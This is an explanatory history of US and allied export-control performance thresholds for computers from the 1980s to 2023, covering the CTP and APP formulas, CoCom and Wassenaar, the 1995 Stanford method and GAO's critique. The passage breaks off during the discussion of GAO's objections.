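# How Export-Control Performance Thresholds for Computers Have Been Revised Since the 1990s

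## What a performance threshold does and who can change it

In export control, a performance threshold is a calculated computing speed above which a computer needs a government license to be exported or falls under stricter conditions. The United States and its allies have set such thresholds since the 1980s to keep the fastest machines away from military rivals without restricting trade in ordinary computers. Because ordinary computers keep getting faster, governments have had to raise the thresholds repeatedly. As of December 2026, the general US threshold is 70 weighted teraflops, and separate limits, which the United States introduced in 2022, apply to chips for artificial intelligence (AI). Some recent AI laws similarly impose duties on developers whose models took more than a stated number of operations to train.

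Starting in 1991, officials rated computers for export using a formula called Composite Theoretical Performance (CTP), measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced CTP for computers with Adjusted Peak Performance (APP), measured in weighted teraflops (WT).

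### Dual-use goods and the Commerce Control List

Computers are dual-use goods, meaning they have both civilian and military uses. *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a briefing for the US Congress, lists simulated nuclear tests, the production of chemical and biological weapons, and battlefield command among the military uses of fast machines. The briefing also suggests that speed is only a rough measure of danger. The designers of the first atomic bombs worked with slide rules, and by 2006 many experts thought a commercial computer was enough to design a nuclear weapon. Faster machines matter more for later, more refined generations of weapons, but even then, simulating an explosion depends on data from real tests, which few countries have.

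An export license is the government's permission to send specific goods to specific parties for a specific use. Most goods leave the United States without one. To find out whether a product needs a license, the exporter checks the Commerce Control List, which the Department of Commerce maintains through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). BIS's *Commerce Control List Overview and the Country Chart* explains the entry numbers. In 4A003, the entry for fast computers, the 4 stands for the category of computers, the A for equipment (as opposed to software or technology), and the last three digits fall in the range for national security. The exporter notes the entry's reasons for control, then looks up the destination on a chart that lists countries and reasons. An X in the cell for that country and reason means that the sale needs a license.

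The sale may still go ahead without an individual license if a license exception applies. A license exception is a standing permission to export a controlled item under stated conditions. The exporter checks that the sale meets those conditions and certifies this by using the exception. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *License Exceptions*, officials can revise or withdraw any exception without notice, and can order the return of a shipment already on its way.

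### One machine on either side of the line

A database server with ordinary processors and none of the AI chips that other entries cover might have an APP of 69 WT. In the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, entry 4A003 covers digital computers with an APP above 70 WT, so it would not cover this server. The server would instead fall under 4A994, which covers slower machines starting at 0.0128 WT and applies only for anti-terrorism reasons. The manufacturer could ship it to Germany or China without a license, unless the buyer or intended use triggered one of the separate bans on particular end users and weapons programs. A sale to Iran would need a license even at this speed.

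If the manufacturer then adds a few processors and the APP rises to 71 WT, the server moves into 4A003, and sales to both Germany and China become subject to a national-security license requirement. The requirement makes little difference for Germany. Commerce sorts countries into tiers by level of concern, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's text of License Exception APP, which is named after the formula, allows computers of any speed to go to Tier 1 countries such as Germany. The German buyer may not pass the server on to another country without authorization, and the exception does not cover nuclear, chemical, biological or missile work. China is in Tier 3, and the text lists no computers that may go there under the exception.

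The manufacturer has to apply and attach a security plan signed by the Chinese end user. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Application Processing, Issuance, and Denial* sets the timetable. Commerce has nine days to approve the application, announce that it intends to deny it, send it back, or refer it to the Departments of Defense, Energy and State. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval or denial, and one that misses the deadline counts as having no objection. If they disagree, an interagency Operating Committee takes up the case and its chair decides within 14 days. A department that disagrees with the decision has five days to appeal to a second committee, which votes within 11. The department then has five days to appeal to a board under the Secretary of Commerce, which also votes within 11, and five more to take the matter to the President. These periods add up to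 90 days, the limit for settling an application or putting it before the President, although the count pauses for a check on the buyer or for consultations with another government.

A difference of less than 3 percent in the server's speed determines whether a sale to China is routine or must go through this procedure. An exporter could try to avoid the procedure by shipping the slower version and sending the extra processor boards later, so entry 4A003 also covers boards designed to combine processors into a machine above 70 WT.

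### Why a fixed number becomes stricter

A threshold that stays the same becomes more restrictive as computers get faster. Suppose that ordinary servers double in speed every *d* years, and that a popular model today runs at a fraction *f* of the threshold. Its successors will reach the threshold after *d* × log₂(1/*f*) years. If speeds double every two years, the successor to a server that now runs at a quarter of the threshold will need a license in four years, even if its customers and their work haven't changed.

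By 2004, the floor of the anti-terrorism entry, 4A994, was too low to distinguish between computers on sale. Until April 2006 it was 6 MTOPS, which the Bureau of Industry and Security compared to the speed of an Intel 386, a processor from the 1980s. Most new desktop computers in 2004 ran at 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS, according to McLoughlin and Fergusson. The present floor of 0.0128 WT is hardly more selective. The 2006 rule's example of a chip that manufacturers expected to be making by the end of 2007 is rated at three times that figure.

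A threshold can also stop having any effect when officials change a related threshold and forget to update it. In the 1990s, Commerce and State had to notify Congress before they licensed certain sensitive goods for countries that supported terrorism, but computers of 500 MTOPS or less were exempt. National-security controls on computers then began at 260 MTOPS, so the exemption covered computers between 260 and 500. When the control level rose to 2,000 in 1998, the exemption no longer covered any computers. Commerce acknowledged in 2006 that officials had "repeatedly overlooked" it.

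Raising a threshold does not necessarily loosen the control. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of 2021 Wassenaar Arrangement Decisions* (2023) raised the general limit from 29 to 70 WT because large database servers, of the kind banks and hospitals buy, were about to exceed the old limit with the newest processors. Commerce expected no change in the number of license applications. The increase was meant to leave room for "a few years' growth." If performance doubles every two years, the 2.4-fold increase leaves room for about two and a half years of growth.

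### Who holds which power in Washington

Congress has the underlying authority over export controls because the Constitution lets it regulate foreign commerce. It has left most decisions to the President, who may impose, revise or remove controls as the country's concerns change. But it has attached conditions by statute, including 60 days' notice before the computer threshold changes.

The National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy, brings together the departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State and tries to settle their differences. Commerce drafts the rule and publishes it in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The other three review it. On individual license applications, Defense looks mainly at national security and regional stability, Energy at nuclear proliferation, and State at a longer list that includes terrorism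 and sanctions. Defense and Energy have additional influence over the threshold because they run some of the fastest computers in the country. When the government wanted to replace the CTP formula, they assessed its computing needs and ran the benchmark tests.

Computer companies have no formal vote, but they know their own product plans better than any official does, and Commerce consults them. Industry groups recommended the limits in the 2023 rule for sharing computer technology with foreign nationals.

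The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, cannot change a threshold either, but it can ask what evidence officials had for one and publish the answer. GAO's *Export Controls* (1998) examines the evidence for an increase the government had made two years earlier. It also points out that US law does not require the President to analyze foreign availability before relaxing a control.

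In export-control law, foreign availability means that buyers can get comparable goods without restriction from sources outside the United States, in enough quantity to make the US control ineffective. GAO took this test from the description in the Export Administration Act of 1979, the main export-control statute of the period. Computers can be sold widely abroad and still fail the test if American companies make nearly all of them and the other producing countries have their own controls. GAO found roughly this for fast computers in 1998. American subsidiaries dominated the overseas market and had to follow US rules, and Japan, Germany and the United Kingdom had similar controls.

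Commerce has used the term "foreign availability" more loosely than GAO. In 2006 its Bureau of Industry and Security justified a new limit partly by the "foreign availability of the computing capacity" in Chinese clusters, systems that link many off-the-shelf computers to do the work of one powerful machine. A country that can build such a cluster has the capacity even if no foreign company will sell it a comparable supercomputer. This looser reading supports a higher threshold than GAO's does, and it arguably better fits the purpose of a control on computing speed. But it sets no obvious limit on how high the threshold could go, because someone with enough ordinary computers can always link more of them.

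### How CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement decide

A US export control does little if the buyer can get the same machine in Tokyo or Munich, so the United States has tried to agree on control lists with other producing countries. From 1949 to 1994 it did this through the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), which aimed chiefly at the Soviet bloc. Galeev and Sastry's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* counts 17 members and notes that no treaty bound them. Every member had to approve a change to the list, and any member could veto another's request to sell a listed item to the bloc.

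Each government still ran its own licensing, so the system depended on each one recording exports accurately. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union obtained restricted control equipment for machine tools from Toshiba Machine of Japan and the Norwegian state company Kongsberg, and used it to make its submarines quieter. The Norwegian trade ministry had recorded the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japan's trade ministry had recorded them as older models outside the CoCom lists. Only the United States tried to control the re-export of goods after the first sale.

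The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has kept a common list of dual-use goods since 1996, has more members and looser rules than its predecessor, CoCom. It had 42 member states in 2023, including Russia. Members revise the list every year by consensus. Each state then writes the agreed changes into its own law on its own schedule and makes its own licensing decisions, so no member can veto another's sale.

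One government can therefore block a higher threshold or a new control. While a higher threshold is blocked, the old one becomes more restrictive as computers get faster. Kevin Wolf, a former Commerce official, argued in testimony (*Prepared Remarks of Kevin Wolf*, 2023) for a new regime, partly because the existing ones cannot deal with some items while Russia is a member. The United States has also tried to coordinate controls with small groups of like-minded states, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Export Controls—International Coordination*.

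The process is slow even when everyone agrees. Wassenaar members agreed in December 2021 to raise the limit to 70 WT. The Secretary of Commerce sent Congress the required report on January 13, 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security published the rule on February 24, and the new limit took effect on March 14, about fifteen months after the agreement. If speeds double every two years, that delay used up half the margin that the increase provided.

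The United States has committed to control everything on the common list, so it cannot raise the limit in 4A003 above the agreed figure on its own. It can add stricter controls, such as 4A994, which has no Wassenaar counterpart. It can also loosen the rule in practice through license exceptions, whose limits it sets itself. Until 1998, national-security controls on computers began at 260 MTOPS, but from January 1996 an American company could send a civilian buyer in China a machine of up to 7,000 MTOPS without an individual license. Both limits applied to such a sale, but only the higher one determined whether the company needed an individual license.

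## 1984 to 1994: from a list of machines to a number in MTOPS

Until the early 1980s American companies made nearly all of the world's fastest computers, so the United States could decide alone who got one. Then Japanese companies began to compete at the top of the market, and in 1984 the United States and Japan agreed to jointly control supercomputer exports. According to McLoughlin and Fergusson, the arrangement supplemented CoCom by covering sales to countries outside the communist bloc. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study sponsored by the Departments of Commerce and Defense, gives a history of the arrangement in its first chapter.

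In the same years, the government was giving up control over exports of cheap computers. Manufacturers around the world were making personal computers by the million, and officials had no practical way to keep them out of communist countries. The Commerce Department lifted controls on the first group, including the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985. From then on, it had to treat ordinary computers and supercomputers differently, so it needed a way to tell them apart.

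### About ten machines and an unpublished test

For its first seven years the US-Japan arrangement worked from a list. The two governments coordinated exports of the ten or so fastest computers, which they identified by name. A newly developed computer came under the same controls if it exceeded 100 megaflops, or 100 million floating-point operations per second. (Floating-point arithmetic handles very large and very small numbers in a form similar to scientific notation, and most scientific computing relies on it.)

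Commerce never published this test as a regulation. It informally told the few companies that made such machines what counted as a supercomputer for a particular sale and which safeguards the buyer had to accept. These could include 24-hour surveillance, software that logged the computer's activity for later review, and limits on who had access.

With so few products and manufacturers, officials could consider each machine individually, but a company planning a new model had no rule to consult. Goodman and colleagues report that manufacturers came to see the licensing decisions as arbitrary and felt that Japanese companies did not have to meet the same standards. Because the terms were secret, American companies had no good way to check what Japan required of a competitor selling a similar machine.

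### From 160 megaflops to 195 MTOPS

The Omnibus Trade and Competitiveness Act of 1988 required the government to define a supercomputer. In December of that year, Commerce proposed defining it as any computer of 160 megaflops or more. The proposal included a standard formula for rating machines and invited public comments. The threshold was the theoretical peak speed of the Cray-1, a supercomputer released twelve years earlier, in 1976.

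Companies worried that the definition was too low. Commerce's second proposal, in January 1990, had three levels, at 100, 150 and 300 megaflops, with safeguards whose strictness depended mainly on the country of destination. The lowest level was the same as the old unpublished test, so Commerce had conceded little on the number itself. Instead, it promised companies that it would review the definition every year, whereas in 1988 it had mentioned only periodic reviews.

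The proposal was not yet final when the arrangement with Japan came into question. Relations with the Soviet Union were improving, manufacturers were pressing for looser rules, and several European companies that were not party to the arrangement seemed ready to sell supercomputers. In November 1990 President George H. W. Bush called for better international coordination of the controls. American and Japanese officials began negotiating in March 1991 and finished on June 6.

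The White House announced the result the next day in *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991), which defined supercomputers as machines above 195 MTOPS. The unit came from CoCom, which had adopted the CTP formula in June 1990. Unlike megaflops, MTOPS also account for whole-number arithmetic and the length of the numbers a machine works with, so officials could rate small and large computers on the same scale. The two units are roughly equal for scientific machines, so the new threshold was somewhat higher than the 1988 proposal and fell between the top two levels of the 1990 proposal.

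The agreement eased procedures for sales to Western allies, which mattered commercially because most American supercomputer exports went to Western Europe and Japan. It required strict safeguards for sales to countries that raised security concerns, such as those that had not signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and the two governments would consult before each of these sales. Each government had 30 days to review the other's license applications. Commerce published the definition and the formula in February 1992, eight months after the agreement. A notice that May sorted countries into five levels of safeguards, from none for trade between the United States and Japan to the strictest level, for countries such as Iran, where applications were generally expected to be denied.

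Fitzwater cited nuclear weapons and missiles as reasons for the control, and Bush told Congress in 1992 that fast computers also mattered for codebreaking, strategic defense and hunting submarines. These are reasons to control supercomputers in general, but they do not explain why the limit should be 195 MTOPS rather than 100 or 400, and Fitzwater's statement gives no other basis for the figure.

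Exporters seemed pleased at first. The agreement freed some machines, such as the Cray XMS, and exporters now had a published rule they could apply to their own products.

### How to calculate CTP

CTP is calculated from a computer's specifications, without running a program. The official method is in a technical note in the Commerce Control List, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Export Administration (now the Bureau of Industry and Security) revised in *Computers* (1994). The Export Administration Regulations' *Commerce Control List* (2001) and the Bureau of Industry and Security's 2006 rule contain essentially the same note.

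The note treats a computer as a collection of computing elements, each typically one arithmetic unit inside a processor. The calculation has three steps.

**Step 1: the rate of each element.** Let *t* be the time in microseconds that an element takes for one operation. Then 1/*t* is the number of operations it can do per second, in millions. For a floating-point element, the rate *R* is the higher of its rates for addition and multiplication:

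*R* = max(1/*t*(add), 1/*t*(multiply))

An element that handles only fixed-point numbers, such as integers, is rated at a third of its addition rate, or 1/(3 × *t*(add)). Many processors are pipelined: they start the next operation before finishing the last one, so they can deliver a result every clock cycle. Under the note, their rate is the speed they reach once the pipeline is full. An arithmetic unit that can add and multiply in the same cycle counts as two elements.

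**Step 2: the adjustment for word length.** The word length *WL* is the number of bits in the numbers that the element works with. Longer words allow more precise calculations, so they count for more. The theoretical performance *TP* of an element is

*TP* = *R* × (1/3 + *WL*/96)

For 64-bit numbers the bracket equals 1, and for 32-bit numbers it equals 2/3. If an element can handle several lengths, the exporter uses whichever gives the highest *TP*.

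**Step 3: the sum over all elements.** The exporter ranks the elements from fastest to slowest and adds them up, counting the first in full and discounting the others:

*CTP* = *TP*₁ + *C*₂ × *TP*₂ + … + *C*ₙ × *TP*ₙ

The coefficient *C* depends on how closely the elements are connected. If they share memory, it is 0.75 for every element after the first. If they have separate memories and exchange data over channels, it falls as the machine gets larger:

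| Position of the element | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| 2 to 32 | 0.75 |
| 33 to 64 | 0.60 |
| 65 to 256 | 0.45 |
| above 256 | 0.30 |

These values assume channels that carry at least 20 megabytes per second for each element. Slower channels reduce the coefficient proportionally, except for the second to twelfth elements if they are rated above 50 MTOPS.

Suppose that a workstation has four processors that share memory. Each runs at 60 megahertz, does one operation at a time, and completes a 64-bit floating-point operation every cycle. A cycle takes 1/60 of a microsecond, so *R* is 60. The word-length adjustment is 1, so *TP* is also 60. The CTP of the workstation is

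60 + 3 × (0.75 × 60) = 195 MTOPS

The workstation's CTP of 195 MTOPS is exactly the 1991 threshold. The regulation covered computers "equal to or exceeding" that figure, so the workstation would count as a supercomputer. With three processors, it would have a CTP of 150 and would not. If its four processors could handle only 32-bit numbers, each would have a *TP* of 40 and the workstation's CTP would be 130.

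The discounts matter much more for large machines. A thousand of the same processors with separate memories and fast channels would have a CTP of about 21,200 MTOPS, roughly a third of the sum of their individual ratings.

The note does not add together the ratings of computers connected by a local area network. Four single-processor workstations on an office network count as four computers of 60 MTOPS each, even if they are all working on the same problem. The note is stricter about elements within a single machine, which it counts as working simultaneously if the manufacturer says they do in a manual or sales brochure.

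The formula also leaves out software. *High-Performance Computing*, an early-1990s paper by Goodman, Levin and other American and Russian specialists, stresses how much software matters for machines built from many small processors. Intel had spent hundreds of person-years on the software that ran its parallel computers, and the hardware was nearly useless without it. A foreign buyer who assembled the same chips without that software would match the machine's theoretical performance but might get little work out of it.

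### Workstations cross the line

Because the government had put desktop machines on the same scale as supercomputers, a fast enough desktop machine could now be classified as a supercomputer. Worldwide sales of workstations were about 500,000 a year, according to the same paper. Only the fastest came close to 195 MTOPS, but the workstation market was very different from the one that the United States and Japan had set out to control in 1984. Around-the-clock surveillance, which the buyer of a supercomputer costing tens of millions of dollars might tolerate, makes little sense for a machine that an engineer keeps next to a desk.

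On February 22, 1993, a month after taking office, President Bill Clinton visited Silicon Graphics, a workstation company in Mountain View, California, and took questions from its staff. According to Goodman and colleagues, one employee challenged him to raise the supercomputer threshold because her company was now building workstations that exceeded it.

The employee's question was not the industry's only way to reach the President. In *Remarks and a Question-and-Answer Session With Silicon Graphics Employees* (Clinton, 1993), the official transcript, Clinton mentions meeting Silicon Valley executives the evening before. A news report from that September, *Clinton Dramatically Raises Export Standard for Supers*, describes weeks of well-organized lobbying by American business. Kenneth Brody, who ran the day-to-day work of the panel that wrote the new policy, said the major trade associations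 and many individual companies had taken part. Brody was also chairman of the Export-Import Bank, a government agency that finances American exports.

The result was part of a plan to increase exports. Clinton presented the plan on September 29, 1993, in *Remarks Announcing the National Export Strategy and an Exchange With Reporters* (Clinton, 1993), and thanked national security officials for supporting the changes, which he called a marked departure from the past. The report behind the strategy proposed asking Japan to agree to a threshold of 2,000 MTOPS, about ten times the existing one. Its purpose was to promote trade, but the National Security Council backed it, so Commerce did not simply overrule the security agencies. Goodman and colleagues conclude from the whole history up to 1995 that much of the debate lacked adequate data or a clear framework for reaching a defensible decision.

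Despite the headline, Clinton had not yet raised the threshold. It was part of an agreement with Japan, so Japan had to agree to any increase. Negotiators met in October and settled on 1,500 MTOPS in December.

Accounts of how this happened differ. McLoughlin and Fergusson write that the United States moved to 2,000 MTOPS unilaterally in 1993, and that Japan protested and raised its own limit only to 1,500. But the rule that the Bureau of Export Administration published on February 24, 1994 set the American threshold at 1,500 as well. The Bureau described this as the outcome of negotiations with the country's partner in the regime, and added that the United States was still seeking 2,000. The rule is better evidence of what the American threshold was. Japan may well have objected to how the United States announced its goal before the talks began, but both countries ended up using 1,500.

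The new threshold took effect the day it was published, with no formal comment period. It came a year after Clinton's visit to Silicon Graphics and five months after the export strategy. Most of the delay therefore came before the government had decided what it wanted. The negotiations with Japan took only about two months.

Computers above the supercomputer threshold required special safeguards, but slower ones could still need an ordinary license. The 1994 rule also changed several of these lower limits. A 1,000-MTOPS computer, which had counted as a supercomputer until the rule took effect, could now be shipped to many countries under a general license, the forerunner of today's license exceptions. For countries on a special nuclear nonproliferation list, the limit for such shipments was 500 MTOPS. China was not eligible, so Chinese buyers still needed an individual license for anything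 above 260 MTOPS. For them, the higher supercomputer threshold mainly removed the special supercomputer rules for machines between 195 and 1,500 MTOPS.

The rule also freed past foreign buyers from any conditions they had accepted on how they used a computer, once that computer became eligible for a general license.

The nearly eightfold increase would have covered almost six years of growth if processor speeds doubled every two years. But manufacturers could also put more processors in each machine. The workstation in the example would need 33 of its processors to reach 1,500 MTOPS, or only 17 if each were twice as fast. A threshold on the speed of a whole computer therefore has to rise both as processors get faster and as machines use more of them.

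### What became of the annual review

Commerce did not keep to the yearly schedule it had promised in January 1990. Over the next five years the government reconsidered the threshold three times: in the talks with Japan in 1991, in the export strategy of 1993, and in a new review that began in February 1995. Only the 1995 review began roughly a year after the previous change.

Goodman and colleagues write that the government tended to put off reviews until industry applied heavy pressure, and that companies were subject to outdated thresholds in the meantime. They recommend a review at least every twelve months. Commerce had said five years earlier that it would do this.

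The promise was weak from the start because it was part of a proposal that Commerce never adopted in that form. The 1991 agreement made it harder to keep, because any change to the threshold now required another negotiation with Japan. Commerce could still study the threshold every year, but negotiating over it that often would be a lot of work for both governments.

Security officials also had little reason to hurry. Goodman and colleagues judge that the controls on fast computers had worked remarkably well during the Cold War, with few known cases in which a hostile country secretly obtained and used a Western machine. An outdated threshold mainly hurt the companies that wanted to export, and officials could reasonably see it as the safer mistake. Those companies had the strongest reason to ask for a review, which probably helps explain why the government usually waited for them to complain.

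## 1995 to 1998: a study proposes a method and the threshold rises to 7,000 MTOPS

The 1994 threshold came out of negotiations with Japan and was not based on a published method. Goodman and colleagues wrote their Stanford study for the review that began in February 1995, with about three months to do the research. That November they published a recommended range for the new threshold and a method that officials could repeat every year and outsiders could check.

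### Three premises and two bounds

According to Goodman and colleagues, export controls on fast computers make sense only if three premises hold:

- Some problems of great importance to national security require a fast computer. Without one, nobody can solve them, or can do so only in a severely degraded form.
- Some countries of concern to the United States have the scientific and military ability to work on such problems.
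- Fast computers have features that allow governments to control them effectively.

The controls have no purpose if there are no such problems or no such countries, and they have no effect if governments can't control the machines. The researchers tested whether the premises still held in 1995 by looking for a threshold consistent with all of them, which required estimating two bounds.

The lower bound of controllability, *L*, is the performance level below which computers are too common and too easily moved for controls to work. Let *W* be the speed of the fastest Western computer that governments can't control, and *F* the speed of the fastest computer that countries of concern have built or obtained for themselves. The lower bound is whichever is higher:

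*L* = max(*W*, *F*)

The upper bound, *U*, comes from military applications. Each application *i* has a minimum requirement *m*ᵢ, the speed of the slowest computer that would be good enough for it. The upper bound is the smallest requirement that is still above the lower bound:

*U* = min{*m*ᵢ : *m*ᵢ > *L*}

A valid threshold *T* then satisfies *L* ≤ *T* < *U*. Officials who set it below *L* would be trying to block machines that buyers can get anyway, while a threshold above *U* would decontrol the computers needed for at least one application that controls could still prevent.

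A government that wants to control everything it can would set the threshold close to *L*, while one that cares only about the applications would set it just below *U*, because a machine between the two bounds doesn't make any further application possible. Goodman and colleagues thought either choice was defensible, depending on how cautious officials wanted to be. They also described a case for going above *U* if the market for the decontrolled machines was large and few applications were lost.

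### Machines too common to control

The researchers admitted that they had no precise definition of "uncontrollable." Control is a matter of degree, and it depends on what cost the government and industry will tolerate. They listed six factors that affect it:

- **Size.** A small computer is easier to move and doesn't need a special room or liquid cooling.
- **Age.** Owners replace computers after a few years, and the maker may not know where the old ones go. One manufacturer said that customers removed half of its high-end systems within four years.
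- **Scalability.** If buyers can add processors themselves, they can turn a small, unrestricted machine into a fast one without the maker's knowledge.
- **Number in the field.** Companies' estimates of when tracking becomes difficult ranged from about 200 machines to several thousand.
- **Distribution.** When resellers handle the sales, no single company can follow a machine from the factory to its user.
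- **Price of the smallest version.** Below about half a million dollars, many university and corporate departments can buy a machine from their own budgets, so the market is much larger.

The workstation company Silicon Graphics made machines that were hard to control on most of these counts. In 1994 its PowerChallenge cost $128,000 with two processors and $1.2 million with 18. Owners could upgrade most machines of this type by switching them off, adding processor boards and restarting them. Silicon Graphics and Cray were confident they knew where nearly all their comparable machines were, but they couldn't know how many processors each one contained.

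Goodman and colleagues assumed that such a machine became uncontrollable about two years after the first shipments, when a successor was replacing it and a second-hand market had developed. This gave lower bounds of about 4,200 MTOPS for 1995, 4,800 for 1996 and 7,600 for 1997, which they summarized as 4,000 to 5,000 in mid-1995 and about 7,500 by late 1996 or 1997. The 1997 figure was less speculative than most forecasts because it came from machines that companies were already introducing in 1995. The two-year lag was more of a guess, and the researchers noted that it might be too long for some models, since manufacturers often made 70 to 90 percent of a workstation's lifetime sales in its first two years.

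Computers from Russia, China and India did not affect the lower bound, because the uncontrollable Western machines were faster. India had nevertheless made progress, partly because of the controls. Its weather bureau received a Cray supercomputer in 1986 under safeguards that kept other scientists from using it. Indian engineers, frustrated by such restrictions and by high prices, began building their own machines from commercial processors. In 1992 they introduced one with 64 processors and a peak speed of 1.5 billion floating-point operations per second.

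The researchers also left clusters of workstations out of the lower bound, although they considered most clusters uncontrollable. Cluster networks were 10 to 100 times worse than the connections inside an integrated machine, so processors spent much of their time waiting for data. In one test, a weather model ran four times slower on a cluster of IBM workstations than on a single-processor Cray rated at 500 MTOPS. The cluster had up to 16 workstations of roughly 40 MTOPS each, or up to about 640 MTOPS in total. Clusters did well on problems that split into independent parts, but the researchers thought it wiser to base a general threshold on integrated machines.

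### The least demanding military applications

To find the upper bound, Goodman and colleagues reviewed about 700 Defense Department applications. Most of the data described the computers that engineers were using or hoped to buy, which might be much faster than they needed. For a small number of applications, the researchers asked the people doing the work to name the smallest computer that could handle it, then looked up that computer's rating.

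A large share of the applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, so export controls could no longer prevent them. These included basic work in nuclear weapons design and codebreaking, two of the main reasons American officials had given for the controls. Goodman and colleagues concluded that neither could still justify the controls.

They found one group of applications above the lower bound, at 7,000 to 8,000 MTOPS, which included developing acoustic sensors, processing radar images, and running the infrared systems that ships use to find and track targets. Another group started at about 10,000 MTOPS and included some data processing on drones, nuclear explosion simulations by countries with test data, and military weather forecasting. A workstation of about 200 MTOPS could run a typical global weather model at 120-kilometer resolution, but a tactical model at 45-kilometer resolution needed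 more than 10,000. The American armed forces ran theirs on Crays rated at 10,625.

In mid-1995, a valid threshold lay between about 4,200 and 7,000 MTOPS. The researchers thought that a threshold of 7,000 would give up control over very few applications beyond those already lost at 4,000, and that it would last through 1996. They saw little reason to go higher. The commercial benefit of a 7,000 threshold would be small at first, because companies had sold only a few tens of machines at that level worldwide. But the researchers expected the price of such machines to fall from several million dollars to under a million within one to three years, which would greatly increase demand.

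### When the lower bound passes the upper

By these estimates, the lower bound would pass the 7,000-MTOPS applications in 1997. A foreign military could then get a fast enough computer for them whatever the United States did, so those applications would no longer set the upper bound. The upper bound would move to the next group of applications, at about 10,000 MTOPS, and the valid range would be roughly 7,600 to 10,000. A threshold of 7,000, which was at the top of the valid range two years earlier, would then be too low.

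Goodman and colleagues expected the same thing to happen again soon, with the lower bound exceeding 16,000 MTOPS before the end of the decade. If it grew steadily after 1997, it would pass 10,000 in about 1998 and overtake the whole second group by 2000. The controls would protect fewer and fewer of the applications that had justified them, though some would remain, such as a planned sonar system that needed at least 120,000 MTOPS to process its data in real time.

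The valid range could disappear in two ways. The lower bound could rise above the performance required by every important application, which would leave the controls without a purpose. It could also come so close to the speed of the fastest computers on the market that there would be almost nothing left to control. Neither had happened by June 1995, when at least 250 of the world's 500 most powerful installations were above the lower bound.

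As algorithms improve, the same problem needs less computing power, so *m*ᵢ falls. Suppose that the lower bound is 4,200 and the only remaining application needs 10,000. If a better algorithm cuts this to 5,000, the government has to set the threshold below 5,000 to keep protecting the application. Once the lower bound passes 5,000, the government can no longer protect the application and has no reason to keep the threshold that low. Better algorithms can therefore be a reason first to lower the threshold and later to stop trying to protect the application. The same problem arises for thresholds on the compute used to train AI models.

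New applications can appear too, usually at the top of the range. Goodman and colleagues recommended a yearly review because of changes like these. Updating the lower bound would be quick and cheap, since most of the information was in sales literature and the trade press. Updating the military requirements would be harder, and they suggested people who wanted looser controls bear some of the burden of proving that an application had become impossible to protect.

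### The January 1996 rule

President Clinton announced the new policy in October 1995, and it took effect in January 1996. William Reinsch, the under secretary who ran export controls at Commerce, testified at a September 1998 hearing that several agencies had made proposals and that the President had adopted the one from Defense (Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs, *GAO Report on High Performance Computers*, 1999). By his account, Defense itself favored looser controls. It increasingly relied on commercial computers but provided less than 10 percent of the manufacturers' business, and it wanted them to earn money abroad and spend it on research that would benefit the armed forces.

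The rule replaced a single supercomputer threshold of 1,500 MTOPS with limits that depended on the country, as GAO describes:

| Tier | Main countries | When an exporter needed a license |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Western Europe and Japan | Never |
| 2 | Much of Asia, Africa, Latin America, and Central and Eastern Europe | Above 10,000 MTOPS |
| 3 | China, Russia, India, Pakistan and others | From 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers and weapons programs; above 7,000 for civilian buyers |
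| 4 | Countries that the United States considered supporters of terrorism | Sales essentially banned |

Officials assigned each country to a tier based on its weapons programs, export controls, membership in nonproliferation agreements, relations with the United States, licensing history and any UN sanctions against it.

The 7,000 and 10,000 MTOPS limits correspond to the two groups of applications in the Stanford study. The 2,000 MTOPS limit has no counterpart in the study and was less than half the lower bound for 1995.

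License applications to Commerce for these computers fell from 459 in fiscal year 1995 to 125 in fiscal year 1997, and approvals fell from 395 to 42. GAO cautioned that the rule might not explain the whole decline. From January 1996 through September 1997, American companies sent 77 computers above 2,000 MTOPS to China and 19 to India, all without individual licenses.

For sales to Tier 3 between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, the controls now depended on who the buyer was, and the exporter had to find out. This was especially hard in China, where telling a civilian institute from a military one could require information that only the US government had. Checking after the sale was also hard. China had not allowed American officials to inspect the computers, though it reportedly agreed in June 1998 to allow inspections. An inspector could confirm that a machine was still in place, but its owner could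 easily conceal how it was used.

### Seventeen computers in a Russian weapons laboratory

After the rule took effect, exporters illegally sent 17 computers to a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory. On July 31, 1998, the Justice Department announced that IBM's subsidiary for Eastern Europe and Asia had pleaded guilty to 17 counts of violating export laws. The subsidiary was fined $8.5 million, the maximum of $500,000 per count. Senator Thad Cochran, who chaired the 1998 hearing, recalled that Russia's atomic energy minister had almost gloated about getting the machines.

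Critics said the sales showed that the government had loosened the controls too far. Reinsch replied that the sales were an outright violation of clear rules. He had a point, because a weapons laboratory still needed a license for any computer of 2,000 MTOPS or more. The critics also had a point, because the new rule had made exporters responsible for recognizing such a buyer. Congress partly reversed this in late 1997 by requiring exporters to notify Commerce before each sale. The case is weaker evidence for the Stanford researchers' claim that the machines were uncontrollable, because the researchers were mainly worried about resold and upgraded computers, whereas here a manufacturer's subsidiary pleaded guilty to breaking the rules.

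### GAO's objections and the replies

Cochran had asked GAO to examine the basis for the 1996 rule. GAO's two reports came out on the day of the hearing. They assessed whether officials had adequate evidence for their threshold and did not try to determine the right one.

GAO first objected that Goodman and colleagues had no empirical evidence that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS were uncontrollable. They had not calculated the cost of tracking the machines, and their limits for the six factors were vague. When GAO asked government agencies, they had no evidence that any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American computer past the limit.

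GAO's witnesses told the hearing that Goodman and colleagues thought their information was sufficient, although they had no figures for how many machines were in use at each speed. The researchers were less sure of their definition and conceded that computers of 4,000 to 5,000 MTOPS did not fully meet it. Reinsch added that companies had given the researchers confidential sales data that they were not allowed to publish.

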